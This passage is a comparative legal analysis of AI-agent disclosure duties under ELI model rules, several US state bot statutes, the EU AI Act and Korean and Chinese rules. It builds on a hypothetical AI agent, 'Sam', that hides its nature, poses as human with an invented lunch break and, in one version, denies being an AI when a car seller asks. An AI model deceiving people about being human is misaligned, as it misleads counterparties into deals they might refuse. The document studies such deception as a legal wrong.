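Under Principle 2, breaking a transparency rule such as this one does not affect the validity of an automated decision unless the law provides otherwise, though other penalties may follow. If a country adopted these principles unchanged, Sam's silence would put the dealership in breach, but the seller's contract would still bind her.

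The Institute returned to the question in the *ELI Interim Report on EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision Making*, completed in December 2023. The report recommends that anyone using a digital assistant to negotiate or conclude a contract should disclose it, at least where consumers might not know whether they are dealing with a human. It also recommends that consumers disclose their assistants to traders. Since a consumer may not know which traders the assistant is contacting, the Institute preferred to require the assistant's provider to build in the disclosure, and to hold the provider liable if it doesn't.

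That is a sensible way to deal with the private man, who could not have corrected a denial he knew nothing about. However, the Institute's project covers contracts between businesses and consumers, so it does not cover his purchase from another private person. The seller cares most about what would happen if consumers had a duty and breached it. The report acknowledges that this is a difficult question but postpones the answer.

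The final *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* followed in 2025 and set detailed design requirements for assistants. The Institute's account of its launch event, *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), describes rules on consumers' control over their assistants, conflicts of interest and warnings about problematic traders, but does not mention self-identification. A short account could easily leave out one design requirement, so the omission is weak evidence that the Institute dropped its earlier proposal.

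Article 22, which the account does describe, could make a counterparty's position worse. It limits the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it if the assistant departs from what could reasonably be expected. A consumer whose assistant unexpectedly denied being an AI might argue that the denial was not his statement. At the event, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether such limits are fair to traders when assistants behave unpredictably. Her concern is sound where the trader asked whether it was dealing with an AI and believed the denial. The Institute is now working on standard contract terms for digital assistants in a project called *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*, due to run until March 2027. Parties could use such a term to promise that a human is negotiating, or to state the consequences if none is.

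### Likely outcomes compared

No court in the seven countries below appears to have decided whether a party can escape a contract because the other side hid its use of an AI agent. There is little case law even on the more familiar problem of errors made by AI systems. In *A Framework for AI-Made Mistakes in German and English Contract Law*, Ismayilzada (2024) reviewed material up to the end of 2021 and called both judicial and academic treatment of that problem rare.

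The results in the table are for a dealership that designed Sam's messages, paid a fair price and still has the car. "Case" means a court has decided a comparable point about human parties, and "inference" means the result follows only from a code, a statute or general principles.

| Country | Silence | Human persona | Denial when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Sale stands (inference) | Seller may cancel if the persona influenced her (inference) | Seller can cancel for deceit (inference) |
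| France | Sale stands unless the dealership knew the point was decisive for her (inference) | Seller may annul if the persona was decisive (inference) | Seller can annul for deceit if the lie was decisive (inference) |
| Japan | Sale stands (case: the 2016 guarantee decision) | Seller may cancel for fraud if the persona influenced her (inference) | Seller can cancel for fraud (inference) |
| China | Sale stands (inference) | A court may revoke the sale if the persona influenced her (inference) | A court can revoke the sale for fraud (inference) |
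| England | Sale stands (case: *Smith v Hughes*) | Seller may rescind if the persona implied a human and influenced her (inference) | Seller can rescind (case: *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*) |
| United States | Sale probably stands, with some room for argument about fair dealing (inference) | Seller may cancel if the persona implied a human and influenced her (inference) | Seller can cancel if she had good reason to rely on the answer (inference) |
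| Singapore | Sale probably stands, though *Quoine* left the equitable rule partly open (inference) | Seller may rescind if the persona implied a human and influenced her (inference) | Seller can rescind (inference) |

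## Bot disclosure statutes in the United States

An American court would probably let the deal stand in version one of the car sale, where Sam stays silent, because the deployer had no duty to say anything. Several states have created such a duty by statute, and most of these statutes leave enforcement to public officials.

### California's 2018 law

California passed SB 1001 in 2018, partly in response to Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election, and it took effect in July 2019. Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, recount that the state Senate first approved a ban on using a bot to mislead people online for any purpose. The Assembly then narrowed it to commerce and elections. Under the final text, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a person breaks the law only if all of the following are true:

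1. He uses a bot to communicate online with someone in California.
2. He intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. His purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication.
4. He does this to encourage a purchase or sale in a commercial transaction, or to influence a vote in an election.

Disclosing the bot clearly and conspicuously is a safe harbour, meaning that it protects the deployer from liability. A deployer who isn't trying to deceive anyone can lawfully skip disclosure.

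The law may not cover Silent Sam, for several reasons. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. "Online" means on a public-facing website or application. If Sam wrote to the seller through a marketplace's chat function, it probably used such an account, but a text from an ordinary phone number fits the definition poorly. An article published by ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, adds that the meaning of "substantially all" is unsettled. A deployer who approved each price himself and left the rest to Sam could argue that Sam was not a bot.

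Intent is also hard to prove when a bot merely fails to disclose what it is. A dealership that programs its bot to mention a lunch break plainly wants sellers to think a person is writing, but one whose bot sends unsigned texts about tyres can say it never considered whether sellers would think so.

The strangest requirement is deception about content. It suits a bot that poses as a satisfied customer, because the false identity makes the review false. But everything Sam wrote about the car in version one was true. Even in version three, a defence lawyer could argue that Sam's denial misled the seller only about who was writing, not about what the messages said. A prosecutor would answer that the denial was part of the content. That seems the better reading, but the wording doesn't rule out the defence's.

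The law does help the seller in one way: it covers a purchase *or* sale, so it can apply to a deployer who buys from a consumer. It also binds private individuals, but the man who had his phone find a hatchback lacked the necessary intent, and his purchase may not be a "commercial transaction".

### AB 410

In February 2025 California Assembly member Lori Wilson introduced AB 410, a bill that would have removed most of these difficulties. The amended text, in the California Legislature's *Bots* (2025), dropped the requirements of intent, deception about content, and a sale or vote. It covered any automated account or application that a reasonable person could believe was human. Anyone using one to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot when it first contacted someone, answered truthfully if asked, and did not try to mislead anyone about what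 it was.

Sam would have broken this law in all three versions of the sale, and also by dodging the question. The last duty would have covered the lunch break. The private man would also have been bound, and because he had to "ensure" that his assistant complied, not knowing what it was writing would have been no excuse. But a deployer who reviewed the messages himself could have argued that Sam was not communicating autonomously. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) explains that this limit was meant to exempt bots under some form of human oversight.

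The seller would not have gained a right to sue. Only government lawyers, such as the Attorney General and district attorneys, could have sued, for an injunction or $1,000 per violation.

Few legislators openly opposed the bill. According to LegiScan's *Bots* (2025), the Assembly passed it 77 to 2 and the Senate's judiciary committee passed it 13 to 0. On 18 August 2025 it went to the appropriations committee's suspense file, a holding list for bills that may cost the state money, and on 29 August the committee held it there. LegiScan records no reason. The only objection in the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *Bots* (2025) was cost, because the bill might bring new cases into the courts, where an eight-hour day costs about $10,500 in staff time.

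### AB 1609

California's next attempt, AB 1609, was much narrower and covers customer service chatbots. Governor Newsom signed it on 28 September 2026, and under the state's usual timetable it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The law applies only to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) prohibits such a business from representing that a customer service chatbot is human. It also requires the business to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person "is likely to be misled" into thinking it is human. The June draft applied only if a reasonable person "would be misled", so the final wording is somewhat easier for a prosecutor to satisfy. The notice must appear in the same medium as the conversation, so a line in a website's terms and conditions would not be enough for a phone call.

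Most of AB 1609 concerns reaching a human. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the company must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) remarked of generative AI chatbots that "everybody hates them" and quoted a survey of 594 consumers in which 81 per cent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant at once. The survey came from a company writing about its own customers' market, so the figure deserves some caution. Still, combining a notice with access to a person answers the moral objection that notices are of little use to people who have no alternative.

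Only a public prosecutor can enforce the law. It expressly creates no private right of action, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts credit reporting agencies and most hospital communications.

AB 1609 probably wouldn't help the car seller. Few used-car dealers are large enough for the law to apply, and a bot that haggles over a purchase may not count as providing customer service. The law also identifies Californian customers by their account address, and she may not have an account. It doesn't cover a private person's agent. The law would cover Anna, the AI tutor, if a very large company offered her services.

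### Maine, New Jersey and Utah

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) prohibits using a chatbot or other computer technology in trade and commerce in a way that "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into believing that they are dealing with a human, unless the consumer receives a clear notice. The state doesn't have to prove that the business meant to deceive, or that anyone was deceived or lost money. A business would violate the statute if its chatbot sent consumers texts that read as though a person wrote them, without that notice.

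The statute applies only to business dealings. *Maine*, a chapter in a legal survey of the state's consumer law, explains that a private, nonprofessional transaction is not trade or commerce. The man with the hatchback therefore does not have to make the disclosure, but the dealership probably does. Its lawyers could argue that buying from a consumer is different, because the definition of trade mainly describes selling.

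The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning the use of bots under certain circumstances* (2019), which the governor approved in January 2020, requires anyone who deploys a bot for electioneering, or to communicate in connection with the sale or advertisement of merchandise or real estate, to disclose the bot clearly at the outset. This requirement applies regardless of the deployer's intent or whether a reasonable person would have been fooled.

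The New Jersey law also defines "person" to include natural persons and does not require the deployer to be in business. On its face, the man buying a car privately breaks the law as soon as his assistant sends a message about the car without a notice. He could argue that the assistant is not a bot, because the law, like California's, defines a bot as an automated online account. The same purchase might therefore be unlawful if the assistant used a marketplace's messaging system but lawful if it texted the number in the advertisement. There is no obvious reason for this difference, which probably arose because legislators in 2019 were thinking of social media accounts.

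Utah relies mainly on disclosure on request. The Utah Legislature's *Required disclosures* (2025) requires a supplier who uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to disclose it if the individual asks. The individual must clearly and unambiguously ask whether they are dealing with a human or AI. "Am I texting with a real person?" should qualify, but "It's so nice to deal with a real person for once" probably wouldn't, even though the speaker has mistaken the AI for a human.

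In regulated occupations such as law and medicine, the duty applies to high-risk interactions even if the person doesn't ask. The law firm Alston & Bird describes these as interactions where a professional collects sensitive health, financial or biometric information, or gives advice that someone may rely on for a significant decision. The notice comes at the start of a spoken conversation or before the start of a written one. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) sensibly justifies the rule on the grounds that people are less likely to expect AI in these settings and so less likely to ask.

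Utah also protects a company from enforcement if its AI discloses that it is AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. That gives a cautious business a good reason to disclose to everybody, even though it must tell ordinary customers only if they ask. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025) notes that legislators postponed the automatic repeal of the state's AI act from May 2025 to July 2027, so these rules will expire then unless legislators renew them.

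As passed, Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required businesses to tell consumers that they were interacting with an AI system unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person, and only the Attorney General could enforce it. In 2025, legislators postponed the date the act would take effect.

The table compares the laws of the other four states.

| Law | Trigger | Timing | Who is bound | Who can sue | Penalty |
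|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1001 | Intent to mislead about being a bot and to deceive about content, for a sale or vote | No fixed time; disclosure is a defence | Anyone, including private people | Nobody is named; unfair competition claims are possible | None specified |
| California, AB 1609 | Claim to be human, or a reasonable person is likely to be misled | No fixed time; same medium as the chat | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Public prosecutors | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 |
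| Maine | Use that may mislead a reasonable consumer | No fixed time | Anyone in trade or commerce | Attorney General; consumers who buy or lease and suffer a loss | Up to $10,000 if intentional; damages or restitution for consumers |
| New Jersey | Sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate, or electioneering | At the outset | Anyone, including private people | The state | $2,500, then $5,000, then $10,000 |
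| Utah, ordinary dealings | A clear question | When asked | Suppliers in consumer transactions | State authorities | Up to $2,500; up to $5,000 for breaching an order |
| Utah, high-risk services | Sensitive data or important personal advice | At or before the start | People in regulated occupations | State authorities | Same as for ordinary dealings |

### Companion chatbots

About a dozen American laws deal specifically with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. These laws generally apply to the company that operates the service, and many require both disclosure and protections for children and for users who mention suicide.

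California's version applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The operator must give notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. Unlike AB 1609, it lets injured users sue. They can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Washington's law requires operators to repeat the notice as a conversation continues. The repetition makes more sense as a reminder to users who have become absorbed in the conversation than as a correction of a false belief, because someone who signed up for an AI companion knew what it was from the beginning. Repeating the notice would do little for the car seller, who needed to be told once, before she agreed on a price.

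None of these laws covers Sam. It has no continuing relationship with the seller, and California's act excludes bots that a company uses only for customer service.

### Whether a breach undoes the sale

None of the four states' general disclosure laws makes a contract void or voidable for lack of the required notice. The seller would need another legal basis to cancel the contract over the violation, and the available bases differ from state to state.

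Maine gives consumers the most direct way to sue, because its chatbot law makes a breach an unfair trade practice. Under the Maine Legislature's *Private remedies*, a consumer can sue for damages, restitution and other equitable relief. The state Attorney General's *The Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act* (2004), part of the Maine Consumer Law Guide, explains that restitution can mean cancelling the contract and getting the purchase price back. The court must also award reasonable legal fees to a consumer who proves a violation, which makes small claims worth bringing. In one case the guide cites, a dispute over a $610 deposit on defective furniture led to more than $18,000 in fees.

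But this remedy, like those in many other states, is only for people who buy or lease, so it doesn't help the car seller. The buyer must also have lost money or property because of the breach. The parent who bought tutoring from Anna can claim such a loss, because she paid for a human teacher and got software. The guide mentions a Connecticut decision that counts getting less than you bargained for as a loss. A customer who books a removal van through an undisclosed chatbot and gets the van has probably lost nothing, so only the Attorney General could act.

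In California, plaintiffs can try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice. Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots* predicted that plaintiffs would use it with SB 1001, which has no private right of action. They might do the same with AB 1609, since that act preserves duties and remedies under other laws. A business could argue that legislators who withheld a right to sue didn't intend customers to sue under another statute instead. The California Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), where Congress had repealed the right to sue under a federal banking act.

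Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), a company had labelled locks "Made in U.S.A." although they contained foreign parts. Although the locks worked properly, the California Supreme Court held that customers had lost money if they would not have bought them without the false label, because some people care where a product comes from. Someone who would not have dealt with a machine had they known it was one could make much the same argument. The argument works best after a false claim to be human, and it still requires a breach by a business, so it can't be used against a private individual.

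The seller could also argue that a contract made in breach of a statute is unenforceable. Unless the legislature has settled the matter, American courts usually weigh the public policy behind the statute against the interest in enforcing the deal. A missing notice is a weak reason to refuse enforcement, because selling a car is lawful and the New Jersey legislature chose a scale of fines for the breach. A rule that cancelled every such sale would also let a seller who had no objection to AI back out for a better offer.

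A disclosure statute could affect her contract more by changing the legal effect of silence. To use the Restatement's rule on silence about a basic assumption, she has to persuade a judge in most states that fair dealing requires a bot to identify itself, but in New Jersey she can cite the statute. She would still have to meet the rule's other conditions, so the statute would not automatically let her cancel. This seems the most promising argument for a seller in version one, but no reported American decision appears to have tested it.

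There are also few reported cases of public enforcement. SB 1001 is more than seven years old, and no published judgment appears to apply it to a sale like hers. This is probably due in part to the law having no penalty clause and requiring proof of two kinds of deception. Another reason may be that people don't complain about bots they never detect.

### AI voices and federal law

Telephone calls are subject to stricter rules than text. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling, which the California Assembly committee described as a measure against scams, also applies to honest callers, who generally need the recipient's consent before calling.

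If Sam had phoned the seller without her consent, she could sue for $500 per call, and a court could triple the sum for a wilful violation. She could not get her car back this way. The Act applies to "any person", so even the private man could be liable if his assistant made the call. The rules also require an artificial-voice message to state at the beginning who is responsible for it, but not that the voice is software. In August 2024 the Commission proposed a rule that would require callers to disclose AI-generated voices at the start.

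California already requires more disclosure for calls made with automatic dialling devices. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a natural voice must first introduce the call, ask whether the person consents to hear the recording, and say whether the recording uses an artificial voice. The rule was plainly written for recorded messages. It is awkward for an AI agent that holds a whole conversation, since a business would need an employee on the line just to introduce it.

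No general federal statute requires AI agents to identify themselves, though the Federal Trade Commission can challenge an undisclosed bot as a deceptive practice. Congress considered a blanket bot disclosure bill in 2018 but didn't pass it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee mentions a newer proposal from two senators that would require call-centre agents to immediately disclose their location or that they are AI, and to transfer customers to an American call centre on request.

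Federal law could also weaken the state statutes. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order itself cannot override a state statute. Only Congress, or a federal agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that, so a company that ignored New Jersey's law because of the order would be taking a considerable risk.

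### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Lamo and Calo argue that a mandatory bot notice forces deployers to say something they might not otherwise say, and that the government must justify the requirement in each setting where it applies. They hold this view while accepting that the notice looks harmless, since it neither censors a message nor names the person behind it.

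A disclosure rule for all bots would be too broad. Some artists build online accounts whose appeal depends on readers not knowing whether a person is writing, and a label would spoil the work. The rule could also do too little about political bots, which do much of their damage through their numbers, by inflating a candidate's following or flooding a discussion. Thousands of labelled bots can do that nearly as well as unlabelled ones.

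Lamo and Calo's most original concern is that enforcement could unmask anonymous speakers. Suppose an anonymous account keeps criticising a local politician, who reports it as an illegal bot. If a person runs the account, that person may have to reveal their identity to prove they are human. The Supreme Court has protected anonymous political speech since *Talley v. California* (1960), which struck down a ban on unsigned handbills. Lamo and Calo noted in 2019 that most people could still prove they were human by holding a lively conversation, but predicted that this would stop working as bots improved. It has stopped working, so the problem is now worse.

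These objections are much weaker in the car sale. Lamo and Calo themselves consider disclosure by commercial bots reasonable, and compare it to the federal requirement that influencers reveal when a company is paying them. Advertisers can usually get their message across without ambiguity about who is speaking. Anonymity also matters less, because a buyer normally has to identify himself to pay for the car and register it.

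The main legal support for requiring commercial notices is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio had disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require the missing information because doing so was reasonably related to preventing deception. The notice "You are chatting with an AI" is similarly short, factual and relevant to the parties' dealings.

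*Zauderer* has limits. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that made pregnancy clinics post information about state services, including abortion, which many of the clinics opposed. Federal appeals courts also disagreed about graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which one court regarded as an instruction not to smoke. A legislature that made Sam announce "AI agents are often unreliable" would face the same difficulty, whereas a statement that Sam is an AI does not imply that people should or shouldn't deal with it.

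The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised the broader objection against AB 410, which covered all conversations, not only commercial ones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that courts review disclosure rules more leniently than restrictions on speech, and that AB 410 left bots free to discuss anything. The committee also drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI's output becomes less closely connected to a human's choices.

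The second reply is a weak defence of a notice. The state is compelling the deployer to speak, not the software, and the deployer has free-speech rights. If Sam's messages count as the deployer's own words when the seller sues on the contract, it would be odd to treat them as nobody's words when the deployer invokes the Constitution. The first reply is better, but it is too broad outside commerce. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeal court blocked part of a Californian law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, because the requirement went beyond ordinary commercial disclosure.

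Commentators who worry about free speech have therefore tended to favour narrow laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that badly drafted labelling rules could silence lawful human speech, and suggests that California's 2018 act might be a good template. The act is narrow in two ways, but only one of them matters much to its constitutionality when it is applied to a sale. Limiting a law to commerce brings it under the more lenient rules for commercial speech. Requiring proof of intent and deceptive content also protects deployers like the dealership in version one, who have no artistic or political reason for silence. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the *Houston Law Review*, recommends expanding the commercial part of the 2018 law, partly so that the law would no longer appear to target political speech.

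Maine's statute fits that advice well because it covers only trade and applies only when a reasonable consumer might be misled. New Jersey's rule for sales is probably defensible too, though a court might ask why a business must label a bot that nobody could mistake for a person. Its rule for electioneering is more open to challenge because it also applies to individuals who use bots to promote a cause. A ban on falsely claiming to be human in a sale is the safest, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech.

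## Disclosure duties in the European Union and Asia

The European Union's AI Act, which applies directly in every member state, puts the main disclosure duty on the provider of an AI system, whereas American bot statutes mostly bind whoever uses the bot. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Article 50(1), reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, requires providers to design systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people learn they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026.

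The fullest official reading of the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but the cover document, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), postponed their application until formal adoption in all languages. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) reports that they appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Some of the Commission's readings go further than the article's wording.

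### Which systems the duty covers

The Commission lists four conditions for the duty to apply. The software must be an AI system, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office reply. It must be intended for a two-way exchange, which excludes a spam filter. The exchange must be direct, and it must be with a human rather than another machine.

The requirement of direct interaction matters most for AI agents. If a customer-service employee uses AI to draft replies but sends them herself, the customer is dealing with her, and nobody has to mention the AI. But the Commission warns that the duty still applies if a person merely could review the messages. To avoid it, a person must properly review the messages, send them and be the one the customer is mainly talking to. A dealership that approves each price and leaves the rest to Sam would therefore still need a notice, although in California the same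 arrangement might take Sam outside the definition of a bot.

The Act exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an undercover AI agent, but not a police chatbot that takes reports from the public. It also exempts systems used only for scientific research, so researchers testing whether people can tell an AI voice from a human one don't have to tell participants which voice is AI.

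### Why the duty falls on the designer

The AI Act borrows its enforcement from EU product-safety law and treats the disclosure notice as a feature of the product. This has a large practical advantage in the car sale. The man who told his phone to find him a hatchback has no duties as a deployer, because the Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. The phone company, as the assistant's provider, isn't exempt and must design the assistant to tell the seller that it is an AI, even if the buyer never thinks about it. In most American states, nobody has to tell the seller this when the buyer is a private person.

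The disadvantage appears when a deployer wants to deceive people. Suppose a software company sells Sam with a proper notice, and the dealership instructs Sam to omit the notice and mention a lunch break. Article 50(1) doesn't mention deployers. The Commission expects people to be informed throughout the system's life "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are", which suggests that the software company should not have let a customer switch the notice off. The dealership is liable under the article only if it is a provider, which it would be if it had built Sam in-house. It could also become one by modifying a bought system and putting it into service under its own name. The Commission's example of a modification is new training data, and it is unclear whether a page of new instructions would be enough.

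### Agents that contact other people

The Commission says the duty covers agents that deal with third parties while doing a task for someone, such as making bookings, managing correspondence, and negotiating or concluding contracts. The provider often can't know in advance whom an agent will contact. In that case the Commission wants the agent built and instructed to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a human, including one acting for a company.

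The Commission also wants agents to disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting". This goes beyond Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission argues that people need to know who is accountable for what the agent does, and it suggests digital identity wallets as one way to prove who that is. This disclosure would help the restaurant in Riedl and Desai's example, which can't tell whom a booking bot is acting for, but it would also stop an undisclosed principal from buying through an AI agent. A court could reasonably hold that such a large change needs clearer wording than the article contains.

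### Form and timing

Providers may choose their own wording and technique, but each person must receive a clear and distinguishable notice no later than their own first interaction with the system. Notifying the phone's owner therefore does not count as notifying the woman selling the car. The table applies the Commission's examples.

| Notice | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| A plain statement at the start of a chat that the person is interacting with an AI system | Yes |
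| An AI label at the top of an email that an agent wrote | Yes |
| A spoken statement at the start of a call that this is an AI-powered assistant | Yes |
| A distinctive tone at the start of a call | No |
| The word "assistant" | No |
| A line on a website stating that its services use AI | No |
| A statement that the system uses LLMs (large language models) | No |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | No |
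| A hidden watermark that only software can read | No |

One prominent notice is usually enough. The Commission worries about "banner blindness", in which people see so many notices that they stop reading them. But it expects reminders where the risk is greater, such as in financial, legal or health advice, complaints handling, AI companions, and conversations with vulnerable people. A provider whose system may interact with the general public must assume that some of those people will be children, elderly or disabled, and adapt the notice to them.

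Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose its nature up front, and again whenever someone asks about it or the conversation suggests that the person is confused. If the seller texted, "It's so nice to deal with a real person for once," Sam would have to correct her, which Utah's statute probably doesn't require.

### When AI is obvious

The exception applies if, given the circumstances, it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. EU consumer law uses nearly the same phrase for its average consumer. The Commission tells providers to identify everyone reasonably likely to encounter the system, including people it wasn't aimed at, and then consider what an average member of that audience would realise. It limits the exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains.

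Its examples of obvious AI include a code-review chatbot, which professional developers know is software, and the characters in a single-player game, which the player knows no human controls. AI in a home appliance also qualifies if it only helps run the appliance. The exception does not cover a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, a realistic avatar in virtual reality, or a helpdesk chatbot whose answers customers may take for a person's. A human profile picture or a natural-sounding voice makes the AI less obvious, so a deployer who gives an agent a human persona can't then argue that it is obviously AI.

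The Commission adds that providers cannot rely on the exception if a system is open to the general public, including vulnerable people who would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI. That is hard to reconcile with the article, which sets the standard at one reasonably well-informed person and allows for context. Nearly every public chatbot has some elderly or very young users, so the exception would cover few chatbots even if most people recognised them at once. A provider facing a large fine despite displaying a cartoon robot on its website would have a decent argument in court.

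Sam's provider could not make that argument, because nothing in a polite text about tyres suggests that software wrote it. The provider also could not rely on everybody having heard of AI agents, because the Commission rejects the inference that people who know such systems exist will recognise one in a conversation.

### Sam's three conversations

The provider may have breached Article 50(1) in all three versions of the car sale, because Sam never gives the notice. The lunch break in version two makes matters worse because it strengthens the false impression that Sam is human, which the notice is meant to prevent. In version three, Sam would break the Commission's rule on answering questions even if it had identified itself in its first message. It would also break the rule by dodging the question.

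The provider's best defence is that the duty concerns design. If the phone company had built its assistant to disclose, tested it carefully, and could show that it disclosed in all but a handful of conversations, one denial would not prove the design defective. The Commission's demand that people be informed "effectively and consistently" weighs against this defence but doesn't settle how much failure the Act tolerates. Authorities will have to decide this fairly soon, because software that varies its wording from run to run will sometimes fail to disclose.

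The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A software firm with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000, while a phone company with a turnover of €200 billion could in theory pay €6 billion. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcing. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the EU's AI Office takes over if one company provides both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Systems already on sale in August had no grace period for this duty.

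The seller, like anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement, can complain under Article 85, which Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle her to any money or to her car.

### What the Act leaves to contract law

Article 50 doesn't address whether a contract made without the notice is valid, so national law decides. German law comes closest to threatening the deployer's contract, because section 134 of the Civil Code voids a transaction that violates a statutory prohibition, unless the statute indicates otherwise. German courts usually uphold a contract when the prohibition binds only one side and isn't aimed at the content of the deal. The used car sale is almost certainly valid, because Article 50(1) binds a provider who may not be a party to the contract, and selling used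 cars isn't prohibited.

The Act could matter more to a claim for deceit by silence, which in Germany requires a duty to speak. If the dealership built Sam itself, it is the provider as well as the buyer, and the seller can cite Article 50(1) as the source of the duty. If it bought Sam from a software company, the duty falls on that company. The strength of her claim would depend on where the dealership got its software, which has nothing to do with how badly it misled her. Article 50(6) leaves room for EU or national rules that impose further transparency duties on deployers, which would remove the anomaly.

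She might instead sue the provider for damages. In *QB v Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that EU approval rules for vehicles protect individual buyers as well as the public, so someone who bought a car with an unlawful emissions device must be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer. A court could read Article 50 the same way, since one of its purposes is to help individuals make informed decisions. But those buyers' cars were worth less than they had paid, whereas she sold at a fair price.

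The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 binds the trader who deals with the consumer, so it is more useful than the AI Act against a dealership that misuses another company's software. It prohibits false statements, and omissions of material information, that are likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. If Sam, an AI sales agent for a car dealership, denies being an AI when a customer asks, the denial is false, and the dispute would be over whether it affected the purchase. If Sam only stays silent, the customer can cite Article 7(5) of the Directive, which treats information that EU law requires in commercial communications as material. The notice required by Article 50(1) of the AI Act arguably qualifies when the AI is a sales agent, though the dealership would reply that the duty falls on the software's provider. The customer would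 still have to show that the omission was likely to change an average consumer's decision.

Since 2022, member states have had to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or an end to the contract. These rights arise under national law, which sets their conditions. The Court of Justice held in *Pereničová* (2012) that a finding of unfairness under the Directive has no direct effect on a contract's validity.

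The woman selling her car gains little from these rules, because the Directive covers practices connected with promoting, selling or supplying products to consumers, and she is the seller. She would be better placed in Britain, where the statute expressly covers sellers like her.

The parent who hired Anna, the AI tutor, has much stronger protection. The Commission points out that under the Consumer Rights Directive, which governs what traders must tell consumers before a contract, AI may be an essential characteristic of a service such as virtual coaching. If it is, the trader must disclose it before the customer commits, even if the AI would be obvious once the lessons began.

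### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires AI businesses to notify users in advance that a product or service runs on generative AI, or on "high-impact" AI such as that used in medicine or loan screening. Businesses that fail to do so face an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

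The Korean Act requires disclosure to "users", defined as people who receive an AI product or service, whereas Article 50(1) protects any person the system interacts with. The private man is a user of his own assistant, and he already knows what it is. The woman he is buying from does not obviously receive any service from it, and a dealership could argue that it was buying her car, not providing her with a service. On that reading, Sam may stay silent in Korea, and the Act does little for people whom somebody else's agent contacts. Anna's pupil is plainly a user and would have to be told before the lessons started.

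China has separate rules for AI that imitates people to form an emotional connection with users. The Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft in December 2025, and the final interim measures took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were dealing with AI and not a person, to repeat this in a pop-up when someone first used the service, logged in again or showed signs of dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. These rules resemble the American laws on companion chatbots and fit Sam just as badly.

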